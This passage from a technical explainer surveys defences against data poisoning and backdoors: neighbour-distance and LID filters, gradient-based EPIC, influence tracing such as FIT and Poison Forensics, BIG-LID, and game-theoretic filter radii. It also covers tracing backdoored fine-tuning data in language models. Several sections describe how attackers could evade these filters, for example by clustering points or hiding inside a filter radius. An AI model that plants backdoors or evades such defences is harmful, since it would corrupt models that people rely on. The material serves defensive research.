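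With ResNet-50 as the image network, the distance to the *k*-th neighbour had an AUROC between 0.968 and 1.000 on all ten attacks. With ViT-B-16, a different type of network, the AUROC ranged from 0.692 to 0.997. The lowest score with each network was on a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

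The distance to the *k*-th neighbour ignores how the nearer neighbours are spaced. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) takes their spacing into account. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 2², or 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³, or 8. The rate at which data points accumulate as a ball around a point expands therefore gives the dimension of the data near that point. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance *r* of the point *x*, and *F*′(*r*) its rate of change. Then

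$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If *F*(*r*) is proportional to *rᵐ*, as it is for data spread evenly over *m* dimensions, the LID is exactly *m*. With real data, researchers usually estimate it from the distances *r*₁ to *rₖ* to the *k* nearest neighbours, where *rₖ* is the largest:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

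Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The four logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, with a mean of −0.592, so the estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. For a point with neighbours at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.051, −0.025 and 0. Their mean is −0.0455, so the estimate is about 22.

Both points have their fourth neighbour at distance 4, so a filter that used only that distance would treat them alike. The first point's neighbours are spread across the distances up to 4, as they would be for a point inside a roughly two-dimensional sheet of data. The second point's four neighbours are all between 3.6 and 4 away, as if it lay outside a group of data. If most of the data has a LID of about two, a value of 22 looks anomalous. However, LID depends only on the ratios of the distances, so neighbours at 36, 38, 39 and 40 would also give 22. An unpoisoned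 point could have a LID of 22 too, if the data has 22 dimensions.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out why moving a point tends to raise its LID. Suppose an attacker moves a point a distance *d* to a new position *b*, and an honest reference point lies at distance *y* from *b*, with *y* larger than *d*. Let *F*_b(*r*) be the probability that a data point lies within *r* of *b*. They proved upper and lower bounds on either side of

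$$\frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(d)\big)}{\ln(y/d)}.$$

If twice as many data points lie within *y* of the new position as within *d*, the expression equals 1 when *y* is 2*d* and 7.3 when *y* is only 1.1*d*. When the new position is far outside the data, it is almost equally distant from the point's old position and the reference point, so the denominator is close to zero and the LID is high. This argument assumes that only one point is displaced. Attack points that move together become one another's neighbours, so their LID need not rise.

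LID alone was an unreliable detector in the CLIP experiments. With ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.993 for a small square trigger but between 0.430 and 0.611 for five other triggers. With ViT-B-16 and a trigger blended into the whole image, the AUROC was 0.129, so attack points usually had a lower LID than clean ones. Flagging points with low LID instead of high LID would have given 0.871, but a defender would have to know to make that change.

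LID can also correct comparisons of density. A simple local outlier score divides a point's distance to its *k*-th neighbour by the corresponding distance for each of its neighbours and averages the ratios. A ratio of 2 indicates a much larger drop in density in high dimensions, because doubling the radius around the same number of points makes the density 2ᵐ times lower in *m* dimensions. In *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) raise each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID. Their method, DAO, beat three standard outlier detectors in experiments on more than 800 datasets. DAO was less useful on CLIP. With ResNet-50, its results were almost identical to those of the uncorrected ratio, and with ViT-B-16, the plain distance to the *k*-th neighbour did better than DAO on five attacks and worse on five.

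Even so, DAO worked as a filter. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model, after which most of the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time. For the square trigger, deleting 1% was enough. At a poison rate of 0.01%, deleting 10% removes about 1,000 pairs for every attack point. Accuracy hardly fell, probably because many of the deleted pairs were useless, such as captions paired with a notice that the image was no longer available.

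### Comparing a point's LID with its neighbours'

A fixed cut-off for LID makes little sense if honest regions differ in dimension. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, therefore divide the mean LID of the *k* nearest neighbours by the point's own:

$$\text{N-LID}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x_i)}{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)}.$$

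Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. A point that resembles its surroundings has a ratio near 1. If the second point in the example above has a LID of 22 and its neighbours average 1.7, its ratio is about 0.08.

In the regression data, the attack points tended to have high ratios. In one example from a dataset of house prices, an attack point had a LID of 5.22 and its ten neighbours averaged 15.07, a ratio of 2.89. The attack may have pushed many points in similar directions, so that they varied in fewer ways than unpoisoned points. The defence therefore reduces the influence of points with high ratios, and the isolated point with a ratio of 0.08 would keep nearly all its influence.

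The ratio becomes a training weight in three steps:

1. Rescale the ratios so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Call the result *v*.
2. Give each point the weight β = 1 − √(2*v* − *v*²).
3. Fit the regression with each point's squared error multiplied by its weight.

The weight falls steeply as *v* rises, from 0.56 at *v* = 0.1 to 0.13 at *v* = 0.5. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried a straight line and a gentler curve, but the steep curve usually gave lower errors, even though it reduces the weight of many unpoisoned points. They thought the unpoisoned data was redundant enough to lose some of its influence. The rescaling always gives at least one point a weight of zero, even without an attack, but accuracy on clean data stayed about the same as without the defence.

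They compared this defence with TRIM, an earlier method that repeatedly fits a regression and keeps only the points with the smallest errors. Unlike the LID weights, TRIM requires the number of clean points as an input. The attack started from points with reversed target values, either exactly mirrored or pushed to the extremes of 0 and 1, and then moved them to raise the validation error. Attack points made up to 20% of the total. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to undefended ridge regression (a standard form of linear regression), first for the extreme start and then for the mirrored one.

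| Dataset | Features | LID weights | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −67%, −68% | −38%, −70% |
| Radio transmissions (simulated) | 111 | 0%, −4% | +32%, +7% |
| Loan interest rates | 88 | −12%, −9% | −2%, −1% |
| Electricity grid (simulated) | 12 | −3%, 0% | −7%, −1% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −76%, −77% | −86%, −62% |

Weerasinghe and colleagues report an error up to 76% lower than without a defence. That figure comes from the hardware dataset, the smallest of the five, with 125 training examples. TRIM did better on that dataset against one version of the attack. Overall, the LID weights beat TRIM in six of the ten comparisons. Their advantage was clearest on the loans and radio data, where TRIM helped little or made the results worse.

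TRIM's results here are also worse than in its original tests, because Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running it. The original code placed the attack points after the clean ones and started by fitting the first *n* rows, where *n* was the number of clean points, so TRIM began with exactly the clean data.

The defence did little on the electricity data, where the LIDs of honest and attack points overlapped heavily. With only 12 features, the LIDs can differ less. A later method from the same group, BIG-LID, combines LID with a measure of each point's influence on the model's error.

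### Raw inputs, features or gradients

All these scores depend on the space in which the defender measures distance. With many dimensions, near and far become hard to tell apart. Half the area of a disc lies within 71% of the radius from its centre. For half the volume of a ball, the figure is 97% in 22 dimensions and 99.9% in 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. If data filled such a space evenly, a point's neighbours would nearly all be about equally far away, and small errors could change their order. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the effect is weaker for them.

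Paudice and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. One of the five filters they tested compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It was the best of the five on the spam data, which had 54 features, and the worst on the digits. With the strictest cut-off and a poison rate of 20%, the error on the digits was 15.5% with this filter and 7.9% with the filter that uses the distance to the fifth neighbour. They attributed the poor result on the digits to the difficulty of estimating density in high dimensions.

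Measuring in feature space reduces the number of dimensions but makes the result depend on the network. For flipped labels, the safest features come from a network that never trained on the suspect labels. For attacks that use a trigger, the CLIP experiments suggest the opposite. Huang and colleagues took the features from a model trained on the poisoned data, and it represented the trigger strongly because of that training. An outside network might barely represent a small patch in the corner, which would leave the attack points among ordinary images. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack may need both kinds of features.

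A defender can also compare gradients. The gradient of a training example gives the direction in which training on it would change the network, so it reflects the label as well as the image. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for isolated points in gradient space to defend against clean-label targeted attacks. These include Gradient Matching, which alters images so that training on them has much the same effect on the network as training on the target with the wrong label.

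Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on data with 500 Gradient Matching points and found that about 8% of those points accounted for the attack's success. The attacker can alter each image only slightly, which isn't enough to make most images' gradients match the target's. The few images that can be made to match move away from their own class during training. Each starts from a different image and follows its own path, so they are also far from one another for a while before the attack takes effect.

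Their defence, EPIC, removes points at that stage:

1. Train on all the data for a few passes, for example ten.
2. In each class, choose a set of central examples, called medoids, that together lie as close as possible to the rest of the class in gradient space. They make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
4. Delete any medoid to which no other example belongs, continue training, and repeat the selection every few passes.

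When 10% of the examples are medoids, each medoid represents ten examples on average, so a medoid that represents only itself is unusually isolated. EPIC saves computation by using only the gradient at the input to the network's last layer.

On 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced the success rate of Gradient Matching from 45% to 1%. Accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%, which nearly doubles the error rate. A milder setting, with 10% of the data as medoids, kept accuracy at 92.50%, but 2.3% of attacks succeeded. When the defender trained only the last layer of an existing network, EPIC did not lower accuracy and reduced the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 86% to 1%. It was less effective against a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent, whose success rate on triggered images fell from 78.54% to 11.55%.

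In a shorter training run with the same Gradient Matching data, the attack succeeded in 25% of trials without a defence, 21% with Peri and colleagues' label vote in feature space, and 2.7% with the gentler version of EPIC. The comparison favours gradients, but the two defences differ in more than the choice of space. EPIC also looks for isolated points instead of disagreeing labels, and it checks the data repeatedly during training.

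As with outlier filters, an attacker could try to evade EPIC by making the effective attack points cluster. Their gradients would have to stay similar throughout training. Yang and colleagues expected this to require too much computation and to weaken the attack, but they did not try it.

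## From one suspected point to its neighbours, and what to do with them

A defender who runs a label vote or a distance test usually doesn't know whether there has been an attack. But sometimes an analyst confirms that one training image contains a trigger, or a user reports that the spam filter let a particular email through. Either discovery can lead the defender to the rest of the attack, because it usually takes a few attack points together to change a prediction.

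### Searching around a confirmed attack point

The obvious first step after confirming an attack point is to look at the training points closest to it. This works when attack points are close together, as in Beta Poisoning and the CLIP backdoors, but less well when they are scattered. In the FLIP attack on truck images, for example, deleting the whole neighbourhood of a confirmed attack point would remove about three honest images for every attack point.

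The confirmed point also shows what kind of mistake to look for. If it is a truck labelled "deer", the defender can examine only the neighbours labelled "deer", most of which will be attack points. This doesn't work for clean-label attacks, whose points have the same labels as honest points of the same class. The defender then has to find out which points caused the harm, and can't do so from resemblance alone.

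### Influence, and retraining without each point

The influence of a training point is the amount by which the trained model's error would change if the defender changed or removed that point. The defender can measure it directly by retraining without the point. Nelson and colleagues proposed this for spam filters in 2008 in a defence called Reject on Negative Impact, which discards examples that lower accuracy. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this method requires 1,000 rounds of training for 1,000 examples and can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features.

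Influence functions replace the retraining with an estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula that Koh and Liang introduced for this purpose in 2017:

$$I(z_i, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta).$$

Here *zᵢ* is one of *n* training points, *z* is a test example, and each gradient ∇L measures how the loss on that point changes with the parameters θ. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The right-hand part, *H*⁻¹∇L(*zᵢ*)/*n*, estimates how the parameters would change if *zᵢ* were left out of training. Multiplying this by the gradient for *z* gives the estimated change in the test loss.

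Suppose a model estimates a single number from 100 training values, 99 of them 0 and one of them 10. If the loss is half the squared error, the best estimate is the mean, 0.1, and *H* is 1. The loss on a test value of 1 is 0.405. Without the 10, the estimate would be 0 and the loss would be 0.5, a rise of 0.095. The formula gives a rise of (1/100) × (−0.9) × (−9.9), or about 0.089.

To trace an attack, the defender pairs the misclassified input with the wrong label the model gave it. Removing a training point with a large positive influence would then make the wrong label less likely.

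The formula assumes a strictly convex loss and a fully trained model, and neural networks rarely satisfy either condition. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, tested it on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10, and both precision and recall were below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

Measuring one point at a time is also a poor way to find a group of attack points. If 50 of them together make the model misclassify an image, the other 49 may still do so after the defender removes one. Each point then appears to have almost no influence, whether the defender measures it by retraining or with the formula.

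### Finding the target and the attack points together

Hammoudeh and Lowd found another reason why influence estimates miss attack points. They trained networks on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks classified every new zero as an airplane. Without the 150 examples, predictions on zeros were close to chance, so those examples caused the error. Yet none of four standard estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential training points.

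The networks had learnt the zeros so easily that the loss on them was tiny, and a tiny loss usually means a tiny gradient. Since the formula multiplies by the gradient, it gives such points almost no influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divide each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. Their preferred score, GAS, adds up the agreement between directions over the course of training:

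$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i, z) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \cos\!\big(g_i^{(t)}, g^{(t)}\big).$$

The sum runs over saved versions of the model. The two *g*'s are the gradients for the training point and the test example, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and *b* is the number of examples per step. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

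The defender doesn't need to know in advance which input the attacker is targeting. The procedure, called FIT, looks for it among the test inputs that the defender cares about:

1. For each of these inputs, compute the GAS score of every training point.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can't distort.
3. Rank the inputs by their κ-th largest result, for instance the tenth largest. A targeted input has an unusual number of very influential training points.
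4. For the most likely target, delete the training points above a cut-off and retrain. Repeat until the model no longer gives the wrong answer.

The table shows the result of the last step when the defender had already identified one target.

| Attack | Attack points deleted | Clean points deleted | Attack success before | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
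| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| Poisoned film reviews | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label images | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0.0 |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the chosen target, so the attack's failure there is guaranteed. The effect on other inputs with the same trigger is more informative. For the speech backdoor, the success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and for the image backdoor it fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

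The stopping rule limits how many clean points are deleted. The defender deletes the most influential points first and stops as soon as the prediction changes, so they don't need to guess the poison rate. In the clean-label test, this deleted about five of roughly 25,000 clean images, a far smaller share than Peri and colleagues' label vote deleted on the same kind of attack.

FIT has trouble with very small and very large attacks. If there are fewer than κ attack points, the κ-th largest score belongs to a clean point. If attack points make up about 10% of the data, they are too common to count as outliers. An attacker could also try to keep the scores low, but when Hammoudeh and Lowd added this aim to the clean-label attack, the target's average rank changed only from 1.16 to 1.28, where 1 is the most suspicious.

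### Clearing one group at a time

Shan and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They begin with every training point under suspicion and clear groups until only the attack is left. Their starting point is one misclassified input and the wrong label it received:

1. For each training point, compute the gradient that would make the network's last layer forget it. This means replacing its label with equal probabilities for all classes.
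2. Divide the points into two clusters by these gradients.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network to forget one cluster while keeping its performance on the rest of the data.
4. Check the loss on the misclassified input, paired with the wrong label. If it has not risen, clear the cluster.
5. Split the remaining points again, and stop when no further cluster can be cleared.

With a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10, the loss on the wrong label started at 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%. Clean-label attacks were harder to separate. Bullseye polytope took about 11 rounds of splitting on CIFAR-10, compared with three for the backdoor.

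Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8%. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, 5,000 of the 50,000 images were attack points, and the reported rates imply that the method wrongly flagged about 25 honest images. Against bullseye polytope, it had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 96.8%, compared with 36.1% and 74.3% for the label vote in feature space. The method wrongly flags fewer honest neighbours because it flags a group only if the group resembles an attack point and the wrong prediction depends on it.

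A wrong prediction can also be an ordinary mistake or result from an input altered after training to fool the model. In these cases, Shan and colleagues expect that forgetting either half of the data would disturb the prediction, so the method clears neither cluster and stops. On each of five datasets, they tested 100 ordinary mistakes and 100 examples of each of four such input attacks, and the method classified none of them as poisoning.

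The attack points that a trace misses may contribute disproportionately little to the attack's success. In one test, the trigger was a pair of glasses worn by people in photographs, and the method missed about 3% of the attack points. Removing those points and repeating the attack reduced its success by 0.08%, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 1.02%. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) reports something similar. Its filter compares each image's features, at several depths in the network, with the average for each class, and deletes the image if the closest class doesn't match its label. The attack points it misses fail to poison the model. Both results fit the finding of Yang and colleagues that a small share of the attack points can account for most of an attack's effect.

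A defender who hasn't seen a wrong prediction can still look for groups in the training data. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, divide the data into subsets such that training on one doesn't improve performance on the others. In their tests on road signs and CIFAR-10, backdoor examples and clean data were incompatible in this sense.

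Sometimes the defender wants to find the person responsible. In federated learning, many participants train one model together without pooling their data, so the defender looks for malicious participants instead of individual points. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, proposed the first method for doing this. Accusing someone requires more certainty than deleting a data point. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might construct a wrong prediction that makes an innocent data supplier look guilty, and recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

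### Tracing the output of a language model

Researchers now apply the same approach to language models, starting from a harmful answer instead of a wrong label. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) search the fine-tuning examples for the nearest neighbours of such an answer. They describe each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model: the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first word (or part of a word) of the answer. They join the two lists and rank the training examples by the cosine between each example's combined list and that of the harmful answer.

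They tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, mixing a small number of harmful or backdoored examples into ordinary instructions. For the backdoor in Llama-2-7B, 99.9% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were attack points. The figure was 8.5% for LESS, a method that compares gradients of the model's parameters, and 5.3% for influence functions. For harmful examples without a trigger, the figure was 99.6%, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for influence functions.

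These results show that the method finds examples similar to the bad answer, but not whether those examples caused it. The inserted texts also probably differed enough from the ordinary instructions to be easy to find. Retraining without the top-ranked examples is a stronger test. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The paper ranks examples by their influence on a trait such as sycophancy, removes some of the ranked examples, retrains the model and measures the trait again. Examples from the same harmful category differed in how much misalignment they produced.

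*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) confirms that some harmful examples do much more damage than others, and finds that the most damaging ones differ between models. A defender who changes models may therefore have to repeat the trace.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the model slightly towards a generated text and slightly away from it, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. The defender adjusts the model for each suspicious output instead of retraining it without each training example in turn.

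### Estimating how many points to treat

A trace from a wrong prediction can stop when the prediction changes. Without one, the defender needs some other way to decide how far down the list of suspects to go. Müller and colleagues estimate the number from the model's own doubts about the training labels:

1. Train a network on all the data, stopping early so that it doesn't memorise wrong labels.
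2. For each training point, record the probability that the network gives to the point's label.
3. Sort the points from the lowest probability to the highest, and find where the curve rises most steeply.
4. Delete everything to the left of that place, retrain and repeat. Müller and colleagues ran the process twice.

If the network were perfect, wrongly labelled points would have a probability of 0 and the others a probability of 1, and the jump would give the exact number of wrongly labelled points. With real networks, the probabilities rise more gradually. The table shows averages over seven small datasets, with 100 to 300 training points each, under an attack that changes labels and then moves the points to do more damage. The missed shares are calculated from the error rates that Müller and colleagues report as shares of the whole training set.

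| True poison rate | Average estimate | Range of estimates | Attack points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 0.9–2.8% | – |
| 5% | 5.7% | 3.7–7.1% | 16% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 7.0–11.3% | 22% |

The estimates are good enough to tell a clean dataset from one with 10% poison. Every curve has a steepest part, so the estimates are never zero, and the method deletes about 2% of the data even without an attack.

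A good estimate of how many points are poisoned doesn't guarantee that the method deletes the right ones. For the spam data at a poison rate of 10%, the method estimated 7.2%. In a training set of 1,000 emails, it would have deleted about 45 of the 100 attack points, along with about 28 honest emails. The honest emails deleted by mistake partly offset the missed attack points in the total.

Müller and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 10% and expected problems with classes of unequal size. The method also depends on labels that conflict with what the network has learned, so it would probably miss most clean-label attack points.

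### Removing, relabelling, down-weighting or asking a person

The defender now has a list of suspects, some of them honest. Suppose a suspect is an attack point with probability *q*. Keeping an attack point costs *h* in extra error, and deleting an honest point costs *c*. The expected cost is *qh* for keeping the suspect and (1 − *q*)*c* for deleting it, so deletion is better when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

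If an attack point does nine times as much harm as an honest point does good, the defender should delete any suspect with a probability above 10%, so a filter can be worth using even if it raises many false alarms. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%. Losing an honest point does little harm when the data contains many similar ones, as in the CLIP experiments, but a lot when the point comes from a rare class or a sparse region.

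Relabelling is better than deletion when the new label is right, because the defender keeps a useful example, but a wrong new label is worse than losing the point, because the defender has in effect flipped a correct label. Such mistakes probably explain why relabelling did so badly in the film-review test by Bal and colleagues. Relabelling can't repair a clean-label attack, since the labels are already correct.

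Down-weighting multiplies a point's loss by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If harm and benefit were both proportional to the weight, the expected cost would be *qwh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)*c*. This is linear in *w*, so the best choice would always be 0 or 1. In practice, a point's effect also depends on the points around it. An attack point with a weight of 0.1 among ten honest points has only about 1% of the total weight in that region. An honest point with the same weight but no close neighbours is still the main evidence about its region. Down-weighting can therefore suppress an outnumbered attack point while keeping most of the information in an isolated honest one. It gives less protection if the attacker chooses a region with almost no honest data, as in the TikTok example.

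Human review avoids some of these mistakes but takes time, and even professional annotators overlooked most clean-label attack images in the study that Han and colleagues cite. Review is more useful for flipped labels, and Müller and colleagues suggest giving an expert the list sorted with the least plausible labels first. Review also guards against an attacker who plants points to make the defender delete too much. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on automatic deletion, beyond which a person investigates. They also mention correcting the model's answer for the identified target by hand, which requires no deletion.

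### BIG-LID: a shortlist, a mixture and a low weight

BIG-LID is a defence for nonlinear regression that combines influence, local intrinsic dimensionality and down-weighting. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues designed it for an attacker who copies some honest points, moves their features a limited distance and adds the altered copies to the training set (*Closing the BIG-LID*, 2021). They model the attack as a game in which the attacker moves first.

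Influence here means the sensitivity of the validation error to a small change in a training point, which the learner measures by the length of the corresponding gradient. This alone didn't separate attack points from honest ones well enough, so the method uses it only to make a shortlist. The LID values alone had a different problem. With 10% poison, there were so many honest points that the attack points hardly showed in the overall distribution. On the shortlist, the two groups are closer in size. The full procedure is:

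1. Compute the LID of every training point, and train a regression model on all the data.
2. Compute each point's influence on the validation error, ignoring points that are already under suspicion, and shortlist a fixed number of the most influential.
3. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the logarithms of the LID values on the shortlist.
4. Add a point to the list of suspects if it belongs to the curve with the higher values with a probability above a chosen threshold.
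5. Give all suspects the same low weight, retrain and measure the validation error.
6. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, and keep the model with the lowest validation error.

The last step limits the damage from false alarms. The method found attack points fastest in the early rounds but kept flagging clean points at a steady rate, so later rounds could make the model worse. By round 80, the list of suspects contained more than half of the attack points in each of the three datasets. Choosing the best model requires validation data that the attacker hasn't poisoned.

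The fourth step assumes that attack points have high LID values, but in the same group's earlier work on linear regression, attack points tended to have lower values than their neighbours. A defender facing that pattern would reduce the weight of the wrong points, and the validation error would be the only protection.

At a poison rate of 10%, the attack raised the mean squared error of an undefended model by 7.4% on data about household appliances, 28.8% on heart disease and 24.4% on house prices. With BIG-LID, the rise stayed below 5% on the appliance and house data at poison rates of up to 6%. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried removing the suspected points, but this increased the error overall, so they reduced the points' weights instead. TRIM, which also discards points, did worse than no defence in most tests, which they attribute to the loss of honest points. Nonlinear models probably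 depend more on individual points in sparse regions, which would explain why deletion did so much harm.

They then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker maximised the validation error minus a penalty for high LID:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta) - a \sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{D}_p} \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x_i),$$

where 𝒟ₚ is the set of attack points, 𝒱 is the validation set and *a* sets the importance of the penalty. With 10% poison, the error rose by less than 1% on all three datasets. Weerasinghe and colleagues explain this by the way LID depends on a point's nearest neighbours. The attacker computes each gradient using the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the point moves, so the gradient can lead in the wrong direction.

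If that explanation is right, we learn little from the test about how secure BIG-LID is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) warned against relying on this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Misleading gradients stop an attacker who follows them, but good attack points may still exist, and another kind of search may find them. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite that paper in support of their explanation, but they tested only an attacker who follows gradients.

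The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the increases of 7%, 29% and 24% come from the ordinary attack on a model without a defence. The more relevant comparison is with the ordinary attack on a model that uses BIG-LID. An attacker can reproduce the ordinary attack by setting *a* to zero, so a well-chosen adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. If an adaptive attack does less, the attacker has chosen a poor penalty or searched badly.

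An attacker could avoid the misleading gradients by searching in other ways. They could try random moves, recompute the true LID after each and keep the moves that help. They could also start from honest points with low LID and move them only a little, or move points in groups, since moving points together need not raise their LID.

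## Setting the filter when the attacker anticipates it

A common filter finds the centre of each class and removes every training point farther than a chosen radius from its class centre. An attacker who knows the radius can place attack points just inside it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, searched for the most damaging attack against such a filter on a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s. The attack points could go anywhere the filter allowed, but most ended up close to a single spot on its boundary.

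A smaller radius forces the attack points closer to honest data, where they do less harm, but it also discards more honest points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, tried filters that kept between 30% and 100% of the clean examples in a data stream that was 10% attack points. The error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90%. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let the attack work quickly.

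### Strength against detectability

The attacker also faces a trade-off, between doing damage and avoiding detection. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested an existing attack that maximised damage without regard to detection. Its target was LASSO, a form of linear regression that also selects features. They mixed two attack points with 40 honest ones, using data about spam, credit applications and congressional votes. Three of four standard outlier detectors always gave the attack points the highest scores.

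Frederickson and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for being conspicuous:

$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c).$$

Here *W* is the damage done by the attack point *x*_c, Λ measures how much the point looks like an outlier, and φ sets the weight of the penalty. In the main version, Λ is zero if the point's nearest neighbour is within a chosen distance and infinite otherwise. The revised attack points rarely had the highest outlier scores. A penalty based on the distance to the *k*-th neighbour worked badly, because the *k*-th neighbour changes abruptly as the attack point moves and the search gets stuck. Weerasinghe and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked BIG-LID.

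The attack did less damage when it had to evade a filter. In a test with 50 honest points in two dimensions, one unrestricted attack point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender rejected points too far from their nearest neighbour, an attacker who stayed within the limit could lower accuracy only to between 93.9% and 94.2%, whether the limit was 1, 3 or 5.

A filter can therefore be useful even if it never catches an attack point. The defender still has to decide how strict to make it.

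### A game over the radius

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this decision as a zero-sum game. The attacker has *N* attack points and chooses how many to place at each distance from the centre, *nᵢ* of them at radius *rᵢ*. At the same time, the defender chooses the filter's radius θ. The attacker's payoff, which is also the defender's loss, is

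$$U = \sum_{i:\; r_i \le \theta} E(r_i, n_i) + \Gamma(\theta).$$

*E* is the damage from attack points that survive the filter, and it grows with their distance from the centre. Γ is the harm from deleting honest points, and it grows as the radius shrinks.

Suppose the defender settles on one radius. The attacker's best response is to put all *N* points just inside it. The defender can then remove them all by tightening the filter slightly, which discards almost no honest data. The attacker responds by moving the points inwards, and the defender tightens again. Eventually the points are so close to the centre that discarding the honest data around them would do more harm than leaving them in. The defender then does better to open the filter fully, and the attacker moves the points back out.

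The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning no stable pair of fixed choices, unless two radii coincide. One is the radius below which attack points do no harm, and the other is the radius below which tightening the filter further doesn't help the defender. Ou and Samavi expect this to be very rare.

A mixed equilibrium does exist. The defender draws the radius at random from several values, with probabilities that satisfy

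$$E(r_i)\,\Pr(\theta \ge r_i) = E(r_{\min}) \quad \text{for every radius } r_i \text{ in use.}$$

*E*(*r*) now means the damage done by a single point at radius *r*, and Pr(θ ≥ *rᵢ*) is the probability that a point at *rᵢ* survives the filter. The smallest radius, *r*_min, is on the right-hand side because a point there always survives. The condition gives the attacker the same expected damage at every boundary. If one boundary gave less, the attacker would avoid it, and the defender could move it outwards to keep more honest data without making it attractive to the attacker.

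The defender computes the mixture as follows:

1. Estimate the damage curve *E* and the cost curve Γ, and guess the number of attack points *N*.
2. Decide how many radii to use, and pick starting values.
3. Find the probabilities that satisfy the condition above.
4. Compute the expected loss, which is *N* × *E*(*r*_min) plus the average of Γ over the radii, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Shift the radii in the direction that lowers this loss, and return to step 3 until the loss stops falling.

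The loop in the published pseudocode keeps running after the loss has stopped falling. Anyone who copies it should end the loop once a step lowers the loss by less than a small threshold.

### A mixture of two filters

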